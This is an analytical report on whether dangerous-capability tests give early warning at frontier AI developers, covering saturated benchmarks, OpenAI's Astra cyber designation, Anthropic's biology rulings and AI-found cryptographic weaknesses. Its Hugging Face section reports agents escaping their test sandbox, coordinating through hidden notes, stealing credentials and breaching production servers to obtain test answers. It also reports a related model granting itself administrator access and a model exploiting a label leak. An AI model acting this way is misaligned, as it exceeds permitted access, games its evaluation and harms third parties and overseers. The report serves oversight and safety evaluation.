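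The forecast proved to be of little use, and its agreement with the date of the High designation was a coincidence. GPT-5.2-Codex, the subject of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), set a new record on the puzzles in December. The High designation for GPT-5.3-Codex came in early February 2026, almost exactly when the extrapolation reaches 95%. But that model only matched its predecessor on the puzzles, and OpenAI saw no material change in peak performance. The designation followed from the other two tests. By April GPT-5.5 had saturated the puzzles, and OpenAI did not run them on the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro.

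### From a rate of progress to a length of notice

If a developer has a usable rate, it can estimate how much notice an alert will give:

notice = (threshold − alert) / rate of progress − testing interval − time to analyse the results

The first term is the time models take to climb from the alert to the capability threshold. The testing interval is subtracted because a model might pass the alert the day after a round of tests, and nobody would find out until the next round. That is the worst case, and on average the developer loses only half the interval.

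Suppose the alert is 4 units of ability below the threshold and models gain half a unit a month. The developer tests every two months and takes a month to analyse the results.

4 / 0.5 − 2 − 1 = 5 months

If progress doubles to one unit a month, the notice falls by four-fifths:

4 / 1 − 2 − 1 = 1 month

If capability rises by two units a month instead of one, the model climbs from the alert level to the threshold in four months instead of eight. Testing and analysis still take three months, so the developer's notice falls from five months to one. Testing more often helps only up to a point, because even continuous testing and instant analysis would give only four months' notice at the faster rate. To get the original five months back without changing its procedures, the developer would have to set the alert 16 units below the threshold instead of 8, where it would go off for many more harmless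 models.

The capture-the-flag scores allow a rough estimate of the notice. If 50% is the alert and 95% stands in for the threshold, although OpenAI never defined it that way, a score rising by 0.72 log-odds a month takes 4.1 months to get from one to the other. A developer that tests every three months, as Anthropic's first policy required, and needs two weeks for analysis would have about 18 days' notice in the worst case. Under Anthropic's later six-month interval, the warning could come more than two months after the threshold was crossed. OpenAI published results for its coding models more often, at gaps of 30 and 49 days between November and February. With a 49-day gap and the same two weeks for analysis, the worst-case notice is about two months. OpenAI has described its cyber safeguards as months of work.

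Capability also rises in jumps, because developers release distinct models. If a single new model covers the distance from alert to threshold, there is no notice, whatever the average rate of progress. Google DeepMind's weapons alert in August 2025 came close to this.

The formula also depends on the test detecting a model that has passed the alert. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) includes a scenario in which tests work up to a certain level of danger and then become much less sensitive, perhaps because the evaluators lack the resources to write harder ones. Under this limit, evaluators have about a 10% chance of missing the crossing of the danger threshold altogether with one set of detection rates, and a 40% chance with another. A saturated test has much the same effect, and changing the testing interval will not fix it.

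### Which tests have worn out

Biology tests reached their ceiling first. When Ho and Berg reviewed the field in June 2025, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models mostly scored below human experts on the published sets in early 2023, but two years later they were clearly outscoring the experts and approaching full marks on most sets.

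Three published sets were especially common. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, many of which seemed like quiz questions to Ho and Berg. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general laboratory work, such as designing protocols and reading figures. Both were largely saturated, but the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, was not. It asks about practical virology problems whose answers should not be available online, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

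These tests reached their ceilings in roughly the order the S-shaped curve predicts, but that order is less informative about danger. Ho and Berg considered it possible that some amateurs were just becoming able to make biological weapons with a model's help, but they thought the tests could be very misleading because question sets almost always leave out complications of real work. They gave more weight to models beating experts on the virology test because it is difficult and focuses on practical knowledge.

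A test's format, as well as its subject, affects how soon models reach its ceiling. Models did well on ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, when it was multiple-choice. After OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into open-ended ones, its models stayed below the expert baseline into September 2026.

By then OpenAI had retired or begun to doubt tests in all three of its domains. The table follows the Astra system card.

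| Domain and tier | Test | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, first tier | Capture the flag | Retired | Saturated |
| | CVE-Bench (known flaws in web applications) | Retired | Saturated |
| Cybersecurity, higher tier | VulnLMP (open-ended search for flaws in real software) | Retired | OpenAI preferred newer tests and expert assessment |
| Biology, first tier | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Retirement under consideration | Possibly saturated |
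| | TroubleshootingBench | Retirement under consideration | Possibly close to saturation |
| Biology, higher tier | Protein binding | Retired | A label in the test environment leaked part of the answer |
| | DNA sequence design | Retired | Another model's predictions served as the answer key |
| AI research | Monorepo-Bench (changes to OpenAI's own code) | Replaced | Becoming saturated |
| | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Replaced | Some problems were unsolvable |

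Saturation explains at most five of the nine dropped tests. The two higher-tier biology tests were dropped while scores were still near the bottom. In the protein test, a model had to identify which of five candidate molecules bound to a target. Exactly one did, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some interim versions of Astra worked it out from an identifier containing "single_true". A model that knows this can expect to be right 20% of the time by guessing, and OpenAI's threshold for concern was only 30%. In the DNA test, a model could have improved its score by copying the grading program's mistakes.

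Whether TroubleshootingBench is saturated is debatable. The test asks for corrections to unpublished laboratory protocols, and OpenAI suspects that models are near its ceiling even though GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 48.0% and Astra 48.4%. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the older GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggested saturation and noise as the explanation. Models could be near the ceiling if many of the reference answers are disputable, because the highest achievable score would then be well under 100%. But scores would also level off if models had stopped improving at this kind of work. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, since counting them as successes raises Astra's to 63.5%. The scores alone do not distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for risk.

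Replacing a saturated test does not always add much notice. When most of OpenAI's original hacking puzzles had become too easy, the company assembled 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7% in the first system card to report on the new set, and OpenAI retired the set with its next major model. Choosing tasks that one model fails centres the test's difficulty just above that model's ability, so the test measures the next improvement well but may be too easy to measure the one after. Astra already scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the public tests that replaced the set.

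The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's AI research tests also saturated, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used language model tests.

### Saturation as a warning, and as the loss of one

One way to read a saturated test is as the warning itself. Models have finished the first tier, so the higher one must be next. This works if abilities arrive in the expected order and a harder test is ready to take over. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, had such a sequence when it examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model solved all of its easier cyber tasks. On expert-level tasks it succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, so the harder tasks still had room to register progress. (The margins of error, 16 and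 19 points, are wide enough that the improvement itself is uncertain.)

The timing also supports this reading. GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's professional hacking puzzles at least four months before the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, so treating the saturated test as a warning would have given correct advance notice.

They would not have known when to act, though. The alarm would have sounded for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI judged to be below Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the newer puzzles, so any successor could gain at most 3.3 points, or about two puzzles out of 63. No score on that test could have distinguished a model below Critical from one above it. OpenAI had to rely on VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched real, well-defended software for days and found promising flaws but never produced a complete working exploit. Without a test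 of that kind, OpenAI would have had no way to measure how close the next model was to Critical once the puzzles were saturated.

Answers to a saturated test may still contain information that its scores don't capture. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests this by simulating saturation with past models. The study took tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, collected transcripts of newer models solving them, and tried to predict from these correct solutions alone how well the newer models would do on harder tasks. The best method, having an AI judge compare transcripts in pairs, cut the prediction error across 16 models to about a fifth of what scores alone would give. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the answers, did not reliably predict better than the scores.

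Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. Removing that reasoning made the errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers can read their own models' reasoning, but outside evaluators would often have to work without it because companies do not consistently release it for closed models.

The method is least reliable when a new kind of model appears. Judges working from late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which had learned to work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics and science, the method failed to improve on the simple baseline in four of ten periods. It did consistently well in coding and cybersecurity, but its record there begins only in late 2025. An early-warning system needs to work for new kinds of models, since a new way of training could plausibly cause a sudden jump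 in ability.

Both readings assume that a model masters easier skills before harder ones, but Astra did not. OpenAI rates it Critical in cybersecurity, yet it evaded detection only 52% of the time on Irregular's single-skill challenges. Those challenges are easier than the attacks the Critical level describes. In Irregular's earlier tests, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 evaded detection 53%, 48% and 54% of the time. Over the same series, success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 72% to 100%. Irregular may not have given every model the same challenges, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two skills.

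If OpenAI had made evasion a precursor and required a pass before considering the higher tier, Astra would not have triggered the warning. One part of the Critical definition requires working exploits against many hardened systems but does not mention stealth, so a model can meet it while being mediocre at evasion. A low precursor score rules out only the routes to harm that require the skill it tests. If a model can reach a threshold by more than one route, the developer needs a test for each, and the amount of notice depends on which route becomes available first.

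## Cybersecurity: the first higher threshold to be reached

OpenAI's Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, is the first model that any of the three companies has placed at a higher threshold, so it is the only completed test of whether a warning comes before a model reaches one. OpenAI first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity four weeks before releasing it. The company raised no formal alarm before then, and several outside experts think an earlier OpenAI model had already reached that level.

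### Six months, then four weeks

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its first model at that level in cybersecurity | 210 |
| 26 May | An AI agent in an OpenAI training run reaches the internet without permission | 100 |
| 27 June | A security alert flags suspicious agent activity, and staff let the evaluation continue | 68 |
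| 11 July | OpenAI's agents run their own code on servers of the company Hugging Face | 54 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident | 44 |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra | 28 |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 2 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | 0 |

OpenAI announced its suspicion on 7 August and wrote that it had reached the conclusion "last night", though a later post dates it to the 7th. Counting from the 6th, the first suspicion of Critical came 182 days, or about six months, after the first High designation. The release came 28 days later.

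The six months gave no advance warning of Critical, because a High designation does not indicate how far away Critical is. Before the first High model, OpenAI had publicly said it expected to reach that level soon. It does not appear to have made a similar forecast for Critical, and its last statement before August was reassuring. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was below the Critical threshold. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model had found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete exploit "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

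Outside testers at the security firm Irregular saw even less change. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates against real, commonly used systems. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so Irregular judged that the capability had carried over from the previous generation and that the new model had not crossed a new threshold. Anyone extrapolating from those two models would have expected little improvement from the next one.

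The August alarm came four weeks before Astra's release, but it probably gave almost no notice of the crossing itself. It was based on tests of Astra run over the preceding few days, and a test can only detect an ability that the model already has. Astra was still in development, so it may have crossed the threshold slightly after the alarm, but OpenAI has not said when in training it crossed.

That is a problem at this tier, because the Critical level requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had some in place by 6 August. According to the Astra system card, it had imposed strict controls on training and evaluation after the Hugging Face incident and strengthened them when it began to suspect Astra. The initial controls were a response to an accident with other models, not to a capability test.

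People outside OpenAI had 27 days between the announcement and the release, and somewhat longer in practice, because at launch OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. On 27 August, three weeks after the suspicion arose, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Five Eyes intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already warned in June, "The timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. That warning came before Astra and was about right, but it named no AI company, so a developer could not use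 it to decide which model to hold back.

### The evidence for Critical

Developers had made the first-tier designations by default. But in its September designation, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met the threshold, and it gave positive evidence from automated tests and from trials that its own experts supervised.

The best-known result, Astra's score on ExploitBench, is the least informative. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixed each one. It measures how far the model gets towards running its own code, and a flaw counts in full if any of five attempts succeeds. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 73.5% under a slightly different scoring rule, according to OpenAI figures relayed in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*.

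OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data contained some of these flaws and that this contamination inflated its score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it cannot have memorised from a published account.

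Sandbox Bench avoids most of the contamination problem, because all but one of its flaws were unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI based the benchmark's 22 challenges on the kinds of software it uses to contain models. Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1, a difference too large to be explained by chance, even with so few challenges. Astra solved four of the five challenges involving runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of the fourteen involving file parsers, and one of the three involving proxies that filter internet traffic. OpenAI puts further layers of protection around such software, so solving a challenge would not by itself let a model escape.

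The expert-supervised trials match the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists set Astra to work on widely used, hardened software and monitored it for safety, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. In the browser trial, it produced a working chain of exploits after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

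GPT-5.6 Sol had got no further than the building blocks of an attack in similar work on browsers, so a trial of this kind can separate a High model from a Critical one. But such a trial is slow, needs scarce experts, and gives a result only once a model can complete the whole attack or comes close.

### What the outside tests found

Irregular also tested Astra, and the results fit the designation less clearly. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, Elite.

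OpenAI's threshold is about hardened targets, so this looks like a contradiction. Effort may explain part of it, since OpenAI let dozens of subagents work for up to 41 hours in total. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". Even within OpenAI's browser trial, the first target was less well protected than the experts had assumed.

There is a second gap between the evidence and the definition. One route to Critical requires working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", but the system card describes two successful trials. The other route requires the model to devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. Irregular's tests of long attacks are closer to this second route. Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does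 not say which route Astra satisfied, though it paraphrases the first in its summary.

The published evidence strongly supports the claim that Astra can break well-defended software without guidance, but gives weaker support to the claim that it can do so across many systems. OpenAI was right to make the designation anyway. A model that can break a current browser in less than two days is dangerous enough to justify the stronger safeguards, and waiting until it had broken enough systems to count as "many" would have meant leaving those safeguards off during further laboratory tests.

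### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of almost 900 tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working exploits. It had reduced the models' refusals for the test and given them no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models found an unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages, used it to get online, and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the solutions to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one.

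Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the work. Astra was not involved.

In one respect this was a harder test than the trials OpenAI later ran on Astra. The agents had no source code for Hugging Face's systems, and a real security team was defending those systems and eventually detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI concluded that advanced models can find and exploit new attack paths in real systems without source code.

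ExploitGym's scores would not have revealed this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not improve their scores.

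Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for each other on the package server. On 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at the time. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to agents and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. When the server failed in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the agents' message board. They had the server rebuilt, and the evaluations resumed.

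If OpenAI had treated the events of 26 May as a capability warning, it would have had 72 days before it suspected Astra and 100 before the release. That reading relies heavily on hindsight, since leaving notes and making one unauthorised web request are far from a Critical attack. The administrator access in June is better evidence, and it still came 41 days before OpenAI suspected Astra. Axios quotes OpenAI as conceding that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff who saw those signals were checking whether a test was running properly, and apparently nobody had the job of assessing what the signals implied about a threshold.

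A further sign came 18 days before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. On 19 July, in a separate test run, another internal model from Astra's family found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but someone who read only that statement would not guess that a closely related model had been breaching OpenAI's own systems.

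### Had an earlier model already crossed?

Four days after the disclosure, Fortune reported that several experts thought OpenAI had passed its Critical threshold without saying so (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion, since the models had worked on their own over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident.

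Johnson also gave the best counterargument. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not include the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, only partly resolves this. OpenAI's agents took full control of a Linux machine inside the company, but they did so using a recently disclosed flaw, so that step does not count as a new discovery.

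The second route to Critical fits the incident better because it has no severity requirement. The agents had only a general goal, to solve the test, and devised the attack on Hugging Face themselves. The framework does not define "hardened target", so it is unclear whether Hugging Face was one.

The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, which OpenAI says took them well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. One could object that no single model did this, but pooled effort should count for the research model if it counts for Astra, which had up to 64 subagents in the trials that led to its designation.

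OpenAI's public position is clearest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it classified as High before the incident and again on 7 August. That classification is defensible because GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role in the break-in and did much worse than Astra on every test that compared them. The research model is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to have reached the Critical threshold before Astra. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, restricted access to it, and promised to take the incident to its safety committees under the Preparedness Framework. In September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so the research model had not received that label before then.

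If the experts were right about the research model, it had crossed the threshold by 11 July, 26 days before OpenAI suspected that any model had, so the notice was negative. If OpenAI was right, Astra was the first to cross and the notice was about zero. In either case, no formal alarm went off in advance.

### Comparable models at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had a model of similar strength before Astra but had no threshold to compare it with. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could at launch find and exploit flaws on its own "in almost every piece of software we pointed it at". In the ExploitBench comparison that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, Mythos Preview scored 74.2% and its successor Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%, both slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol.

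Anthropic's description sounds like the first route to OpenAI's Critical level. It does not establish that the model would qualify, because it leaves open how well defended the software was and how serious the exploits were. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold, so it never had to decide whether the model had reached one.

Google DeepMind has no higher cyber threshold either, and the alert threshold that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached belongs to the first tier. A Google model with Astra's abilities would reach a level that Google has defined, but so would much weaker models.

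Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. For a company without a higher threshold, such an incident may be the first public sign of what its models can do.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a discovery that falls largely outside these definitions. Working independently, each company had used unreleased models to find flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics rather than in the code. The companies reported them to the US government and say they pose no immediate threat to the public. They also say the flaws do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies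 are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers working exploits and complete attacks. A mathematical weakness in a cipher does not count as either until somebody turns it into a practical method and uses it, although it could eventually expose far more systems than a flaw in one browser. The cyber tests in the Astra system card all cover software or networks, and none involves attacking the mathematics of a cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but neither had published a score or a level of ability at which it would act.

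There was a public precursor, however, on 28 July, when Anthropic described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to cut the expected number of steps to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other sped up the best attack of its type on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither affected any system in use. But Anthropic noted that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, and it urged researchers to consider what they would do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences.

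Anthropic and three universities also built CryptanalysisBench, a public collection of ciphers for measuring this ability, which Anthropic said it would use to track new models. It is the closest thing to a published indicator for the December findings, but it was released without an alert score, and the July work suggests two reasons why one would be hard to rely on. First, a routine test could easily mistake a failed attempt for inability. In the first runs on AES, the model answered that improvement was impossible and stopped, and it made progress only after a researcher insisted on new ideas. Second, successes are slow to check. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked, and that delay shortens any warning.

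The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) the day after the July results, thought the timing was fortunate because the world was already replacing its older public-key methods. New attacks could expose weak candidate replacements before anyone depended on them, unless AI undermined all the hard problems at once. The December statement is consistent with his hopeful case, because the replacement standards still stand.

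Outsiders cannot calculate how much notice the July results gave, because the companies are withholding the discovery dates and say only "in recent months". The public had 130 days between the July post and the December statement, but if the models found the weaknesses in August, the developers had a few weeks' notice at most.

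## Biological and chemical weapons: warnings of expert-level help

No developer can fully test whether a model can help with a new biological weapon, because that would mean making the weapon. With cyberattacks, OpenAI's specialists could watch Astra attack a browser and check that the attack worked. OpenAI did not place Astra at its higher weapons threshold when it released the model, and Anthropic did not place any model at its own higher threshold in its rulings up to November 2026. In June, however, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as near that threshold.

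First-tier tests concern people with little training and weapons that already exist, so a grader can compare a novice's plan with a published method. The higher tier concerns experts, who already know the published methods, and agents that nobody has made, for which graders have no method to compare against. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called this threat "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations", and the company had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most. Developers instead use harmless biology to test models on parts of an expert's work.

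### OpenAI's four proxy tests

OpenAI assumes that a model must get past several bottlenecks to reach the Critical level, including coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. Its four current tests all address design. In each, the model must predict laboratory results it has not seen, on the theory that someone who can predict the effect of a change can skip much of the trial and error.

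| Test | What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsid packaging | How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | How single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its activity | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry | How well three bat coronaviruses get into cells through 35 mammalian receptors | 0.45 | 0.75 |
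| Viral co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a virus of bacteria and in the DNA rings evolving alongside it | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

The scores are on different scales. The capsid score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model ranked every variant correctly, and the protein score is roughly the share of the variation that the predictions explain. The co-evolution score is a penalty for giving a low probability to mutations that then occurred. If it is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, Astra typically gave such a mutation a probability of about 1 in 290,000, and the threshold requires about 1 in 12,000, which is about 24 times higher.

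Astra came closest to the threshold on the capsid test, where it covered about three-quarters of the distance from the 0.288 scored by a simple, freely available protein model. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 0.529 on that test. On cell entry, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43, the released version of Astra 0.42, and a helpful-only version of Astra, trained without refusals, 0.45. On the protein test, the score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40 for the released Astra, but the helpful-only version scored 0.35, so up to half of the gain could be ordinary variation between versions of one model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from High to Critical between the same two models.

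The thresholds are informed guesses. OpenAI set the capsid threshold with advice from internal and external experts. For the three new tests, it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts, and for co-evolution it also used a statistical baseline drawn from earlier mutations. It calls all of these thresholds preliminary and says setting each new one "is difficult". Experts can estimate what score on a human protein would impress them, but no data connect that score to the ability to design a pathogen.

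A comparison with Anthropic shows how much the interpretation of a capsid result depends on the cutoff a company chooses. Both companies use capsid data from Dyno Therapeutics, which engineers gene therapies. Anthropic counts a result as notable if the model's reasoning alone beats the free protein model, and every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward has done so. The tests differ, since OpenAI supplies 5,000 labelled examples and Anthropic's basic version supplies none. Still, Anthropic lists Mythos 5's capsid result among its strongest evidence that the model crossed a capability threshold, while OpenAI treats Astra's as a reason to rule out a crossing.

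A larger gap in coverage is that a model could fail all four tests and still be able to run a laboratory on its own through the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated threat. That ability would also put the model at Critical, and it may require no new design because regulated threats already exist.

### The tests OpenAI dropped

The two earlier design tests would have been worse guides, because one leaked part of the answer through a label and the other used a second model's predictions as its answer key. OpenAI had set the tests' thresholds after a survey of 20 experts, and it ran both tests on Astra a final time.

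Astra scored 0.0% on the leaky test, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 20% for guessing. A capable model that scores below chance has probably misunderstood the question or hedged its answers, so the result is weak evidence of its ability in biology. On the other test, Astra beat a free design tool in 11.27% of tasks, far below the 90% threshold. Both results would have supported "not Critical" by a wide margin.

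OpenAI had started work on replacement tests before it evaluated Astra. The change was sensible, but the new tests had almost no history. Without a record of how fast scores rise, nobody can say how much warning the tests would give.

### What SecureBio found

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested pre-release versions of Astra, and OpenAI summarises the group's results in the system card. Astra set records on the Virology Capabilities Test (57.8%) and on a newer version of it (57.7%). Expert virologists had averaged 22.1% on the original. Astra scored 65.9% on a separate test of knowledge about human pathogens, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.5%. On another benchmark, the score fell from 67.6% to 61.6%.

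SecureBio's percentages exclude the questions that Astra refused. In OpenAI's run of the virology questions, Astra scored 55.8% when refusals were counted as errors and 63.1% when they were counted as successes. SecureBio's virology score and both of OpenAI's are far above the expert average.

Troubleshooting virology experiments is mostly a first-tier skill. SecureBio's longer tasks are more directly relevant to helping experts. In one, an agent has to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. The helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. Both versions of Astra that SecureBio tried were also the first models it had seen produce designable proteins within the task's limits on time and computing power.

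Astra also gave the first answer to earn full credit on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio's reviewers doubted whether that answer would work in practice, and the average score rose only from 0.726 to 0.728.

These findings are compatible with the flat results on OpenAI's proxies, because predicting a measurement and building specialist software are different skills. A model that predicts poorly by itself could still help an expert by getting the right tools running. Tools alone are not enough, though, since Astra still fell well short on the co-evolution test when OpenAI gave it several specialist biology models. A developer watching only the four proxies would have missed most of the improvement that SecureBio measured.

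### Anthropic's rulings, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

Since May 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly assessed whether its models reach its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. That month, it judged Claude Opus 4 to be below this threshold, although the model's planning trial had been inconclusive for the first, lower threshold. The higher threshold originally concerned state weapons programmes and is now called CB-2.

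| Model | Evidence that it was below | Evidence pointing the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.6 critical failures per plan in a virology trial, against a line of 1.8 | Scored 0.732 on bioinformatics tasks where human experts scored 0.623 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 6.6 critical failures in the same trial; experts found few original insights | Scored 0.603 on creative biology questions, where people with PhDs scored 0.14 |
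| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4.3 critical failures; no expert gave it the top grade | Nearly matched leading experts at modelling and designing RNA sequences |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | No attack plan survived review without critical gaps | Generalists using the model outperformed specialists |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Weak strategic judgement and ideas in expert tests | Anthropic held its ruling "with some uncertainty" |
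| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Most participants said they could not have finished in time without it |

The virology trial allows a rough comparison of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure, and Anthropic treated an average below 1.8 such mistakes as notable. The February report gives 5.6 mistakes for Opus 4.6, but the April card for Mythos Preview gives 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Both figures for Opus 4.6 are more than three times the 1.8 threshold. The table uses the April card's figures because that card compares all the groups side by side.

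Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to Anthropic's reliance on this kind of evidence for Opus 4.5. He thought the ruling depended mostly on a single text-based trial, the model was extremely close to the threshold, and it was unclear how much confidence the trial deserved. He agreed with the ruling, but largely for reasons outside the system card, such as continuity with earlier models. Opus 4.5 was not close to the threshold by the count of critical failures, but his doubt about the trial still holds, because a good written protocol does not show that anyone could carry it out. He also asked for outside review of the biology evidence.

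Automated tests no longer influenced the decision on Opus 4.6. The model passed the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three, and it beat human baselines on other tests. Anthropic still judged it to be below the capability threshold because experts found it good at summarising literature but weak at original work. The company rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

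The ruling on Mythos Preview depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own rule, which then used the words "significantly help". Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already qualified because they made threat actors more productive. It applied a stricter standard, requiring help comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text, which it did in May.

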